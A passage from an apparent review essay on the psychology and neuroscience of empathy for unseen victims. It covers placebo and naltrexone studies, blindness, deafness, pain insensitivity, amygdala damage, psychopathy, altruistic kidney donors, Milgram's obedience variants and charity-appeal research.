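Researchers can also test whether the two kinds of pain share a mechanism by changing one and measuring the other. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave about half of their participants a pill with no active ingredient. A doctor told them it was an expensive and highly effective painkiller. To make this convincing, the experimenters then gave them weak shocks and let them believe the shocks were strong. Each participant later lay in the scanner, receiving shocks and seeing signals that a second person was receiving them too. The second person was an actor who never got shocks. Participants knew that this person hadn't taken the pill.

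In an experiment with 102 people, the dummy pill reduced participants' own pain by 0.79 standard deviations compared with a group that took nothing. It also reduced their estimates of the actor's pain by 0.52 and the unpleasantness they felt when the actor was shocked by 0.44. Activity in the insula and cingulate was also lower, by 0.46 for their own shocks and 0.40 for the actor's. In a second experiment, 50 other people all took the dummy pill, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioid painkillers. Naltrexone cancelled the pill's effect on their own pain, and those who took it also rated the actor's pain higher.

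This is better evidence than overlap, because the experimenters caused the change. If sharing another's pain were unrelated to feeling one's own, a pill taken for one should not affect the other. The result fits theories in which concern draws on a person's own feelings, including those of Hoffman, Millidge and Byrnes. It fits less well with a theory in which the sight of distress alone produces concern, since both groups saw the same things.

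A more mundane explanation, though, is that participants used their own experience as evidence of what others feel. Someone who has just found the shocks mild has some reason to think they are mild for everybody, and so less reason to be upset when another person gets one. This wouldn't require empathy to share a circuit with her own pain. She knew that the actor hadn't taken a painkiller, but people are bad at correcting for such differences. Rütgen and colleagues themselves say that naltrexone might have changed empathy only indirectly, by changing what participants felt.

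They also left out ten people in the placebo group because the pill hadn't worked on them, but could not make a similar selection in the comparison group. The remaining placebo takers may therefore have been unusually suggestible. The experiment also didn't test signalled pain alone, because a coloured arrow announced each shock but a photograph of the actor's face, looking pained or neutral, appeared as the shock arrived. The arrow was red before painful shocks to either the participant or the actor, so the pill also changed how much pain the participants associated with red.

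Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, that the dummy painkiller also changed how people experienced touch. This suggests that its effects go beyond pain, although they argue that the role of opioids in empathy is specific to pain. Results with pictures of injuries are mixed. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports less activity in the posterior insula, which handles bodily sensation, while *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* finds no reduction specific to areas that handle bodily sensation. The newest study, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026), again uses naltrexone and again links first-hand and empathic pain.

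### Training on faces, testing on reports

For the famine donor, the most useful decoder would be trained on visible distress and then tested on written reports. Skerry and Saxe (2014) came close in *A Common Neural Code for Perceived and Inferred Emotion*. They looked for patterns of brain activity that stay the same whether people perceive an emotion or infer it, and found them in the medial prefrontal cortex. In one part of that region, the pattern also appeared when participants had emotional experiences of their own. This is some evidence that the brain converts perceived and inferred emotions into a common form, which is roughly the input required for Byrnes's learned predictor. But the study was about emotions in general, and an inferred emotion isn't necessarily one that somebody has described.

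More recent work has extended decoders to other kinds of suffering. *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, from March 2025, trains them on videos of people being excluded or separated from each other and includes tests on pictures of pained faces and injured bodies. The victims are still visible in both the videos and the pictures.

Any such result would need repeating. In *Cross-modal decoding of emotional expressions in fMRI*, researchers trained decoders to tell fear from anger using brain scans of people looking at faces, then tested them on scans of the same people making those expressions. They succeeded in the first session but failed in the second.

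### Learning histories and motives

Even if a decoder trained on brain responses to crying faces could identify perfectly when someone was reading a famine report, it would not show how that response developed. A scan shows only how a brain responds at the time, and the response could have spread from other people's cries, from the reader's own hunger or from what she had heard in church. To study how such responses develop, researchers could teach one group of adults about an invented illness using films of crying patients and another group using plain text, then scan both groups as they read about a new patient.

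Brain activity is also a poor guide to what a person wants to do. Bruneau and colleagues observe that an interrogator, as much as a social worker, needs to know whether someone is suffering. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which the insula pattern common to felt and observed pain also appeared in response to disgust and unfairness, and disgust may lead a reader to stop reading instead of helping. People whose dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responds more to others' suffering do tend to offer more help later, but closer attention to the victim might explain both the extra activity and the extra help.

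Most of these experiments gave participants no chance to help. The placebo takers couldn't stop the actor's shocks, and readers couldn't help Joe with his ankle. A reader's insula might respond strongly to Joe whether or not she would give up five dollars to help him.

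## People who lack a cue, a detector or the feeling itself

A brain scan can show that a region is active while someone reads about Joe's ankle, but not whether the reader would care less without that region. Studying people who have lost one part of the response to suffering, or never had it, can help answer this. For example, if concern for unseen victims grows out of hearing cries, it should be weaker in people who grew up without hearing any.

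In the theories of Blair and Byrnes, childhood experience trains responses that last into adulthood, so someone who loses a detector at forty may already have learned to respond without it. An early loss is a better test, but it gives a child years to learn the same responses another way. So even if people blind from birth care about others as much as anyone does, sighted people may still have acquired their concern by looking at faces.

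### Growing up blind

Byrnes doubts that inborn reactions to facial expressions are the main source of social feeling, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler (2023), in *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, tested something close to this. They played 40 short recorded stories to each of 29 people with severe visual impairments and 27 sighted people. Some stories were about neutral subjects such as hobbies, others about illness or loss. After each story, listeners rated how they felt, from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

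The average rating was 0.81 after neutral stories and −1.35 after sad ones, with no detectable difference between the groups. The result was the same when the researchers counted only the 19 visually impaired people who had been impaired since birth. The listeners' feelings also did not depend on whether the storyteller was blind or sighted.

This gives Byrnes limited support. Only 14 of the 29 were totally blind, so some of the others may have seen faces close up. The listeners rated their own mood, which measures emotional contagion rather than empathic concern. They could also hear the actors' voices, which Landmann and colleagues think conveyed the sadness. The researchers add that many earlier studies in which people felt more for those with similar experiences used written stories. Readers may therefore rely more on their own past when there is no voice to hear. A test in Braille would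 be closer to the famine donor's situation.

Other research has found differences between blind and sighted people. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes an experiment in which Galati and Cattaneo asked 19 adults blind from birth, 21 with visual impairments and 20 with normal sight to recall emotional episodes from their daily lives. The frightening episodes that sighted participants recalled involved danger to someone else as often as danger to themselves, while blind participants recalled only dangers to themselves. Blind people may care just as much about other people's safety but have fewer occasions to fear for it, since they can't see a toddler heading for the road. If so, they also have fewer chances to learn to connect their own fear with someone else's danger.

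*Social cognition in the blind brain* reports that blind children have some difficulty working out what others think and feel, though they may catch up later or learn to use other cues. *Enhanced Chemosensory Detection of Negative Emotions in Congenital Blindness* reports that people blind from birth tended to be better than sighted people at identifying fear and disgust from body odour. Blindness removes only visual distress cues, so studies of blind people can show that concern for others can develop without seeing faces, but not that it can develop without any cues.

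### Growing up deaf

Deafness should be a more direct test of the theories that begin with crying. In *Empathy Development in Preschoolers With/Without Hearing Loss*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 129 deaf or hard-of-hearing children and 121 hearing children at a centre in Beijing. Parents filled in questionnaires twice, a little over a year apart. One item was "When another child cries, my child gets upset too". On a scale from 0 to 2, both groups averaged 0.54 for emotional contagion the first time. The second time, the deaf or hard-of-hearing children averaged 0.53 and the hearing children 0.59.

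Li and colleagues report that the deaf children did less to help and comfort others, but the difference was small. The deaf children scored 0.90 against 0.96 at first and 1.10 against 1.13 later, and scores within each group typically varied by about 0.4.

The gap is clearer in older children. *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents* (Netten, Rieffe and colleagues, 2015) compared 122 deaf or hard-of-hearing children with 162 hearing children, aged 9 to 16, in the Netherlands and Belgium. An experimenter pretended that a friend had cancelled a trip to the cinema, and later that she couldn't find her pen, though the child could see it. The deaf and hard-of-hearing children paid more attention to these events than the hearing children (2.5 against 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3) but gave less support (2.6 against 2.9). In questionnaires, they also reported less understanding of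 other people's feelings and less desire to help.

Netten and colleagues don't report a significant difference in emotional contagion between deaf and hearing children. But the deaf children averaged 1.9 and the hearing children 2.1, a gap as wide as the one for understanding. The lack of a reported significant difference is therefore weak evidence that deafness leaves contagion intact.

Missing out on conversation may have affected the deaf children more than not hearing crying. Those who used spoken language or went to mainstream schools scored higher than other deaf children, though still lower than hearing children. Netten and colleagues point out that hearing children learn a great deal about emotions without being deliberately taught, and that deaf children have fewer opportunities for this. That would fit theories in which children learn concern from what adults say. Missed speech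 may also explain the results with the pen, since a child who didn't catch what the experimenter said might not have known she needed help.

Few of these children grew up without any sound. Most of the Chinese children used hearing aids or cochlear implants, and the Dutch and Belgian children received their first hearing aids at an average age of about two. The children could also see others their age cry. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently would be more informative, because they don't hear crying but can still converse with their parents. But only two of the 122 children in Netten's study used sign language alone.

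### Never having felt pain

Very few people are born unable to feel pain. If concern for others generalizes from a person's own bad experiences, as Millidge argues, these people should find it hard to care when someone else is hurt. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

The patients judged painful situations described in words to be about as painful as other people did, and they were about as ready to infer pain from a facial expression. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt in which the victim's reaction could not be seen or heard, they rated the injuries as less painful and found them less upsetting than other people did. Patients who scored higher on a measure of empathy gave higher ratings, but there was no such connection in other people.

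So the patients depended on distress cues more than most people do. Someone who has shut her own finger in a door can imagine the pain when she sees it happen to a stranger who makes no sound. The patients had no such memory, so they needed to see the stranger's face. This counts in favour of theories in which people draw on their own feelings to respond to others when the victim gives no sign of distress.

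The patients' normal ratings of described injuries are harder to interpret. The patients have heard all their lives that broken bones hurt, so they could rate the injuries correctly without being moved by them. The ratings therefore don't show whether the patients would be willing to give something up to help, as a famine donor must be.

Danziger and his colleagues later scanned patients' brains. *Walking a fine line* reports that the sight of pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in the patients, who had never felt pain, as well as in other people. According to the British Psychological Society, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective, but only among the patients. The researchers suggested that the patients were imagining another's emotions to compensate for a sensation they couldn't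 simulate.

*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions two other possibilities. The insula and cingulate may respond to anything important, or the patients' brains may have developed differently because they never felt pain. Either would make it risky to draw conclusions from these patients about how empathy normally works.

The patients can have other unpleasant experiences, such as fear, bereavement and illness. On Millidge's theory, some of the badness of those experiences could attach to a general idea of suffering, and from there to pain. The results therefore count against only the narrowest version of his theory, in which people can mind a particular kind of suffering in others only if they have had the same kind themselves. Byrnes's learned predictor could also still work in these patients, because it deals with feelings such as stress as well as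 pain.

### The woman who didn't look at the eyes

An American woman known as S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that can deposit calcium in the brain. The disease has destroyed almost all of her amygdala on both sides. In the 1990s researchers found that she couldn't recognise fear in other people's faces, and many took this as evidence that the amygdala detects it.

In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues (2005) found a different explanation. S.M. didn't spontaneously look at people's eyes, which are the main sign of fear in a face. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became entirely normal. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist quoted in the Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes*, has argued that the amygdala isn't needed to perceive fear, but helps direct attention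 to the whites of widened eyes. On this view, S.M. lacks something closer to the infants' early interest in wide-open eyes than to an understanding of what such eyes mean.

*A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people whose amygdala is damaged later in life recognise fearful faces normally. It describes a proposal that S.M., whose damage came early, needed her amygdala to learn about such emotions but not to use what she had learned. This would fit the idea that a detector trains a learned predictor and then becomes less important. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which S.M. was told where to look, because the instruction shouldn't have helped if she had never learned what fear looks like. Perhaps early damage stops people from developing the habit of looking at eyes, while those who lose the amygdala later keep the habit.

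It is also uncertain how early the damage usually begins. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease (UWD)*, describe a 19-year-old man with the disease but no significant calcium deposits in his brain. Such deposits are more common in older patients. Some people with the disease may therefore have had a working amygdala throughout childhood, and slow damage gives other brain regions time to take over its functions.

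S.M. doesn't seem to lack concern. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) repeats a story she told researchers about meeting a homeless man under a freeway ramp in midwinter and giving him her only coat and scarf. She could see that he was cold without having to detect fear, and because she feels so little fear herself, she may have been less wary of approaching him. This is a single anecdote, but it seems to count against the idea that her brain lacks the basis of concern.

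### What psychopathy leaves intact

Blair's theory predicts that people who respond weakly to distress cues will not learn to care about causing distress. Psychopathy is the main evidence for it. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists several ways in which psychopathic people resemble those with amygdala damage. Both groups startle less when they expect something unpleasant, learn less from punishment, report less fear, and are worse at recognising fear in faces, bodies and voices.

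In 2012 Amy Dawel and her colleagues combined 26 studies and found that psychopathic people had difficulty recognizing several emotions, not just fear and sadness. A fault in a detector that responds only to distress wouldn't explain this wider difficulty.

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, studied distress that people know of only through words. They showed 40 volunteers, mostly students, statements such as "You better watch your back" and asked how acceptable it would be to say each one to someone. Volunteers with more psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35, or about 12% of the variation). Psychopathic traits were not significantly correlated with the weight volunteers gave to physical harm in a separate questionnaire (−0.13).

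With 40 people, those two correlations aren't clearly different. But Cardinale and Marsh report the same pattern from two further studies, in which they separately varied whether the victim in a written dilemma was hurt and whether the victim was frightened. Since nobody in these studies saw a face or heard a scream, the results suggest that whatever is missing in psychopathy also affects concern for people who exist only in text.

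Psychopathic people may lack the feeling rather than the detector. Volunteers with more psychopathic traits were less likely to say that the threats would frighten them, and this statistically accounted for part of the link between their traits and their moral judgments. Cardinale and Marsh quote a psychopathic sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but didn't see why it mattered: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". Psychopathic people do find pain unpleasant, and they judge physical harm much as others do. They seem to mind others experiencing roughly what they would mind experiencing themselves, as Millidge and Byrnes would both expect.

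If the distress detector in psychopathic people is only weak, a stronger signal should set it off. In 2009 Baardewijk and colleagues reported that making an opponent's distress more noticeable reduced aggression in children with psychopathic traits. In *Psychopathy and aggression*, Maretti tried to extend this finding to students and adolescents in four experiments with computer games. None of the experiments supported it, and in three groups, noticeable distress made participants with psychopathic traits more aggressive.

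Age might explain the difference, but the games may also have contributed, because an opponent's distress is a sign that one is winning. In Byrnes's model, people who regard someone as an enemy welcome that person's misery, so a stronger cue would make matters worse. The 2009 result is therefore weak evidence that a strong enough cue can restore concern.

Psychopathy doesn't establish whether the weak response to faces or the lack of concern comes first, either. Responding weakly to faces may keep a child from ever coming to care about other people, or the child may respond weakly because someone who doesn't care about other people has little reason to study their faces.

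### Measuring how generosity falls with distance

For concern about distant people in particular, researchers have a more direct measure. *Social discounting* is the tendency to give less to people the further they are from oneself socially. In the usual task, participants think of people they know and rank them by closeness. Number 1 is the closest friend or relative, and number 100 is a stranger or someone they barely recognise. They then decide how much money they would give up for each. The amounts typically follow the curve

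*v* = *V*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount a person would give up for someone at social distance *N*, *V*<sub>0</sub> is the value before discounting, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls with social distance. If *V*<sub>0</sub> is $80 and *k* is 0.05, the person would give up $76 for their closest friend, $40 for person number 20 and $13 for person number 100. If *k* were a quarter as large, the amounts would be $79, $64 and $36. A change in *k* therefore affects generosity toward a stranger much more than generosity toward a best friend, which barely changes.

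*Social discounting of pain* cites research in which boys with antisocial behaviour had steeper social discounting curves. The measure is limited because the people on the list may not be suffering. The person at number 100 could be well off and live on the next street.

### Five women in South Africa

The disease that damaged S.M.'s amygdala is unusually common in Namaqualand, a region of South Africa. The form found there damages mainly the *basolateral amygdala*, which helps rats weigh outcomes, and spares the parts that produce fast reactions such as freezing. Unlike S.M., people with this form have stronger fear responses than average.

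They are therefore a better test of learning than of detection. In *The Human Basolateral Amygdala Is Indispensable for Social Experiential Learning*, Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019) conclude that people need this region to learn from their experience of others. Byrnes also places the amygdala in the part of the brain that learns. If an inborn response extends to strangers through learning, these people should have particular trouble caring about strangers.

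That is what Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, seemed to find. They asked five women with the disease and 16 similar women without it to divide sums of money between themselves and eight people, ranging from the person they felt closest to to a random stranger on the street. The women with the disease gave less overall, and their generosity fell more steeply with distance. Differences in empathy, personality or social network size didn't explain this. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?*, the women with the disease were as generous as the others towards people close to them.

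Tobias Kalenscher, the study's lead author, writes in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity* that one of the five patients was ungenerous to everybody, including her closest friend. The evidence for a loss of generosity towards distant people in particular therefore comes from only the other four.

It also doesn't fit easily with what women from the same group have done in other experiments:

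| Task | What the women with the damage did |
|---|---|
| Dividing money with people at different distances | Gave much less than others to distant people |
| Entrusting money to a stranger who may not return it | Sent more than others, even to partners who had cheated them |
| Deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save many | Refused, even at the cost of thousands of lives |
| Squeezing a handle to earn money for someone else | Squeezed as hard for strangers as for loved ones |

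The last of these is the strongest evidence against the idea that the women care less about distant people. Kalenscher and the neuroscientist Jack van Honk began the experiment in November 2025 so that the women wouldn't have to divide a sum of money. People without the damage squeeze much harder for those they love. If the women had lost their concern for strangers, they should have squeezed even less for them than other people do. According to Nautilus, Kalenscher thinks the women can't trade off their own benefit against someone else's. If so, the money task showed that they had difficulty choosing, not that they lacked concern. Squeezing takes effort, though, so it also involves some trade-off.

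Kalenscher suggests in Scientific American that the women fall back on simple defaults that they may have formed in childhood. They keep the money unless the other person is very close, they assume that people can be trusted, and they never do harm. These defaults fit all the results, but only because he assigns a different one to each task. Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist who wasn't involved, finds the wider theory intriguing but not yet entirely convincing, according to the same Nautilus article.

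The responses to moral dilemmas are hard to explain on Blair's theory. He holds that the amygdala links harmful acts with the victim's distress, so damage to it should weaken the aversion to harming people. van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, found the opposite. Some of the women explained that causing harm, even for a greater good, "hurts too much". The victims were imaginary, so no distress cue produced that reaction. Blair could reply that the women learned the aversion before the damage became serious, and nobody knows how much of their amygdala was working in early childhood.

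Damage elsewhere can reduce helping too. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* reports that people with damage to this region, which in Blair's theory receives the amygdala's signal, were less willing to work for another person's reward. When the work was for someone else, effort deterred them about twice as much as it deterred people with damage to other brain regions. They were as willing as anyone to work for their own reward, so the damage had not simply reduced their motivation in general.

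### People who give a kidney to a stranger

A few people donate a kidney to a stranger. They are among the clearest cases of people making a large sacrifice for a victim they haven't seen. If responding to distress cues leads to concern for unseen suffering, these donors should respond strongly to the cues.

*Psychopathy to Altruism* describes research in which donors had a larger right amygdala than other people, even after adjusting for brain size. They also responded more to fearful faces and less to angry ones. Grossmann and colleagues place donors at one end of a range and psychopaths at the other. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* compared 29 donors with 28 other people and reports that the donors' brain responses to another person's distress were more similar to their responses to their own.

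Donors also discount less. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, gave the social discounting task to 217 people who had done something exceptionally costly or risky for others, and to 58 who hadn't. Converting the researchers' logarithms gives the following discount rates, where 100% would mean the same *k* as the comparison group:

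| Group | Whom they helped | Discount rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney donors | An anonymous stranger | 26% | 11–65% |
| Kidney donors | A particular person | 38% | 16–90% |
| Liver donors | Mostly a particular person | 15% | 3–68% |
| Humanitarian aid workers | People in crises | 31% | 12–80% |
| Marrow donors | A stranger | 53% | 20–141% |
| Heroic rescuers | Someone in immediate danger | 49% | 11–209% |

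People who donate a kidney to a stranger have a rate about a quarter of the usual one, so in the earlier example they would give number 100 $36 rather than $13. But the ranges are wide, and a flatter curve doesn't consistently go with helping someone out of sight. People who gave a kidney to a particular person also had flatter curves, while marrow donors, who help strangers they haven't met, didn't differ reliably from the comparison group. A flat curve may be a sign of general unselfishness.

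The donors don't appear to be overwhelmed by others' suffering. In the full study, which included 347 altruists, the rescuers, the aid workers and both groups of kidney donors all reported less personal distress in emergencies than other people. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* finds no difference between donors and others in overall self-reported empathy. A strong first response to fear followed by calm would resemble the pattern seen in the helpful infants in Grossmann's experiment.

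Principles may also contribute. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 other people. The donors were more concerned about harm and more inclined to think that everyone's welfare should count equally, but they were no more willing to harm one person to benefit many. A donor may have reached her view about equal welfare by reasoning, as Singer describes, or she may hold it because distant people already matter to her.

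The amygdala's role is less certain than the research on kidney donors alone suggests. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of many kinds of giving, finds that regions involved in reward respond consistently but results for the amygdala are mixed.

Researchers also study donors after the operation. Donating a kidney may lead people to see themselves as someone who helps strangers, and to answer questions about money accordingly. They may also pay more attention to frightened faces because they have spent time with seriously ill people. Scanning many people and waiting to see who donates would avoid this problem, but donation is so rare that the sample would include hardly any donors.

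Training people to care is more practical. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023), a scanning study, included people who had trained in loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct warm wishes first towards those they love and then towards strangers. This resembles what Mencius recommended to King Xuan. The training didn't make them more generous to distant people, but they found the decisions harder.

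## How people treat victims they cannot see or hear

Everyone sometimes has power over a person whose suffering they can't see or hear. Researchers can test how much distress cues matter in such cases by keeping the victim's situation the same and changing how much of it other people perceive. Stanley Milgram did this at Yale in 1961 and 1962, in experiments designed to study obedience.

### Bringing the victim closer

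Milgram's participants thought they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told them to give a man, called the learner, an electric shock whenever he got an answer wrong, and to raise the voltage each time until it reached 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks weren't real. In four versions of the experiment, Milgram changed how close the participant was to him. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the results, which they checked against his handwritten summary sheets:

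| Where the learner was | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, without crying out | 26 of 40 |
| In another room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 |
| In the same room, with the participant holding his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |

Hearing the learner scream made almost no difference to obedience in Milgram's experiments, which fits poorly with Blair's early theory that the sound of crying makes an attacker draw back. But the first version was not entirely without cues, since Milgram reported in 1963 that the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts.

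Obedience fell much more when the two men shared a room. The participant could then see the learner's pain, but he also had to face the man he was hurting, so shame may have stopped some participants as much as concern did. The drop from 25 to 16 obedient participants could also be due to chance, although the drop from 26 to 12 is unlikely to be.

Other versions suggest that participants cared about a man they could hear but not see. When Milgram let them choose the voltage, only one of 40 went to the maximum. When the learner was a friend or relative, three of 20 did, half the rate for a stranger whose hand the participant had to hold down. The relationship may have mattered more than how much of the learner's pain the participant perceived. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), from SWPS University in Poland, is consistent with this. It reports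 that people can be less obedient if they have taught the learner than if they only test them. Milgram never let participants choose the voltage for a learner who made no sound, which would have been closer to how people treat an unseen victim.

Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 versions, with 740 participants. They found less obedience when the learner was closer, even after allowing for other differences between the versions. But only one version put the learner out of earshot, only one put him in the same room without contact, and only one involved touch, so the pooled analysis adds little about distance to the four results in the table.

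### What the participants believed

Many participants in Milgram's experiments doubted that the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analysed 656 questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found that full believers gave lower shocks in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment.

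People who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say later that they had never believed the shocks were real. If their answers were honest, though, those answers affect how to read the table, because a participant who can't see the learner has less evidence that he is being hurt. Moving the learner closer might reduce obedience by convincing people that the shocks are real, without increasing their sympathy for him.

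The same answers are also modest evidence that concern doesn't depend only on distress cues. Participants in a given version heard much the same cries, or none, but those who thought the victim was real tended to stop sooner. Sympathy for the learner may not explain this either. If it made people stop, more empathic people should have stopped earlier, but Uzelac and Yang report in *Obedience to Authority* that a later partial replication found little or no effect of participants' general level of empathy.

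*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings of the sessions. The fully obedient participants broke the rules of the memory test in 48.4% of the shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who later refused to go on. Most often, they read out the next question while the learner was screaming. He couldn't have heard the question, so this made the test pointless, but it may have helped them ignore him, much as Byrnes thinks people look away from suffering. The tapes can't show whether they did it for this reason or because they were flustered.

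Refusing to go on didn't reflect only concern for the learner, either. According to Kaposi's *'Please continue'*, participants quit as soon as they found the experimenter rude.

### Two later versions

Milgram ran his versions one after another and used only men in the four that varied distance. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb have since done a fairer test, described in Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). They randomly assigned 160 men and women to different room arrangements and stopped everyone at the tenth shock, marked 150 volts. Of the 80 people in the same room as the learner, 57 gave all ten shocks, compared with 70 of the 80 in a separate room. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though most people gave every shock even with the learner in the room.

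A distress cue can also affect people who know that nobody is suffering. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) asked 34 people to give shocks to a computer-generated woman. Of these, 23 could see and hear her, and she appeared increasingly uncomfortable until she demanded to stop. The other 11 received her answers as text and saw no protests. All 11 gave all 20 shocks, and so did 17 of the 23. That difference could be chance, but 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. By the end, the heart rates of those who could see her had risen by about eight beats a minute. Two of them later admitted that they had tried to help her by stressing the correct answers as they read them out.

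All the participants knew she wasn't real, so mistaking her for a real person can't explain these reactions. Either an innate detector that responds to a face or a voice or a learned reaction that people can't easily switch off would produce them. It is less clear why the text group was so untroubled, because they didn't receive the woman's protests, and they couldn't see or hear her either. A third group that read her protests as text would have shown whether words alone could make people want to stop.

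### Faces in charity appeals

Charities mostly raise money for unseen victims, and they can choose which cues to add to their appeals. Deborah Small and Nicole Verrochi reported in 2009 that people felt more sympathy, and were more likely to give, when the victim in an appeal looked sad rather than happy or neutral. People who saw a sad face felt sadder themselves, and this accounted statistically for their greater sympathy. The effect was weaker when people thought carefully. Every version of the appeal showed a face and only the expression changed, so this is about as direct a test of a distress cue as the research on charity offers.

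Other studies suggest that a face doesn't need to look distressed to increase giving. In 2013 Alexander Genevsky and his colleagues asked people to give money to orphans shown either in photographs or as silhouettes. People gave more to the orphans in the photographs. Many brain regions responded more to the photographs, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in anticipating rewards, could account for the larger gifts. People gave more when a photograph evoked pleasant arousal, and unpleasant arousal didn't explain the difference.

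In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) similarly found that the muscle that pulls the cheeks into a smile was more active when people saw one needy child than when they saw two. People also gave slightly more for one child. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* reports that decisions to give involve reward circuits that also respond to pictures of newborns and to their cries. But those circuits are involved in many kinds of decisions, so the overlap doesn't show that giving grew out of a response to babies.

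These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people give mainly to end the unpleasant feeling a distress cue causes. They fit better with a theory in which people find the prospect of someone's relief pleasant. In Byrnes's model, for example, a friend's happiness is rewarding for the same reason that a friend's misery is unpleasant. But people may also smile at a photograph because the child is sweet, or because they look forward to feeling generous.

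### A particular victim

The *identifiable victim effect* is people's tendency to give more to a particular person than to unidentified people with the same need. The original study, Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (2003), found the effect without using faces or names. In the laboratory, people were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been determined than if they had yet to be determined. Outside the laboratory, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already selected the family than when it was going to select one from the same list, even though they learned nothing more about the family.

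If that result holds up, the thought of a specific person can increase concern without a distress cue. But later evidence for this effect is weak. In Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), people gave more in response to an appeal describing one named child, with a photograph, than to one giving statistics about millions of people. The paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. It failed, with an estimated effect of zero and an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in donations. Lee and Feeley had combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to 0.25% of the variation.

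A related experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov also failed to replicate. According to *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making*, people in the original were willing to give about the same amount to save one sick child or eight, but gave much more when they saw the single child's name, age and picture. When another team repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the pictures nor the number of children made a detectable difference. Participants offered about $3 of an imaginary $5, and slightly less if the children were Russian.

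The imaginary $5 may have been too small to show a difference, since many people offered all of it. Even so, a photograph and a name probably add little to the average donation. The studies of sad faces and silhouettes belong to the same body of research, so some of the same doubt applies to them until someone repeats them with large samples.

### One child or eight

Feeling may also decline as the number of victims grows, which researchers call *compassion fade*. Västfjäll and colleagues asked Swedish students to give to a poor girl named Rokia, a poor boy named Moussa, or both. When the money was imaginary, they offered 37.7 crowns out of 70 to a single child and 26.3 to the two together. With real money, they gave 24.5 to a single child and 21.5 to the two together, a smaller difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. *Helping one or helping many*, which combines 95 samples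 totaling 13,259 people, also finds that people give less help to larger groups of victims.

In one of the Swedish experiments, each person saw a long series of appeals, and donations and pleasant feelings were higher for the early ones. Extinction would produce this pattern, because the thought of a needy child came up repeatedly without a cry. But boredom would produce it too, and a single session can't show whether the feeling returned the next day.

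Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, propose that compassion fade occurs because people prevent the strong feelings that crowds could arouse, expecting those feelings to be costly. Another explanation is that crowds never arouse emotion because emotions respond to individuals. In the study, 120 students read about either one child or eight from Darfur, in Sudan. Half knew they would later be asked how much they would donate. Students who didn't expect this request felt more compassion for the eight children than for the one. Those who expected it felt slightly less for the eight, although this difference could be due to chance.

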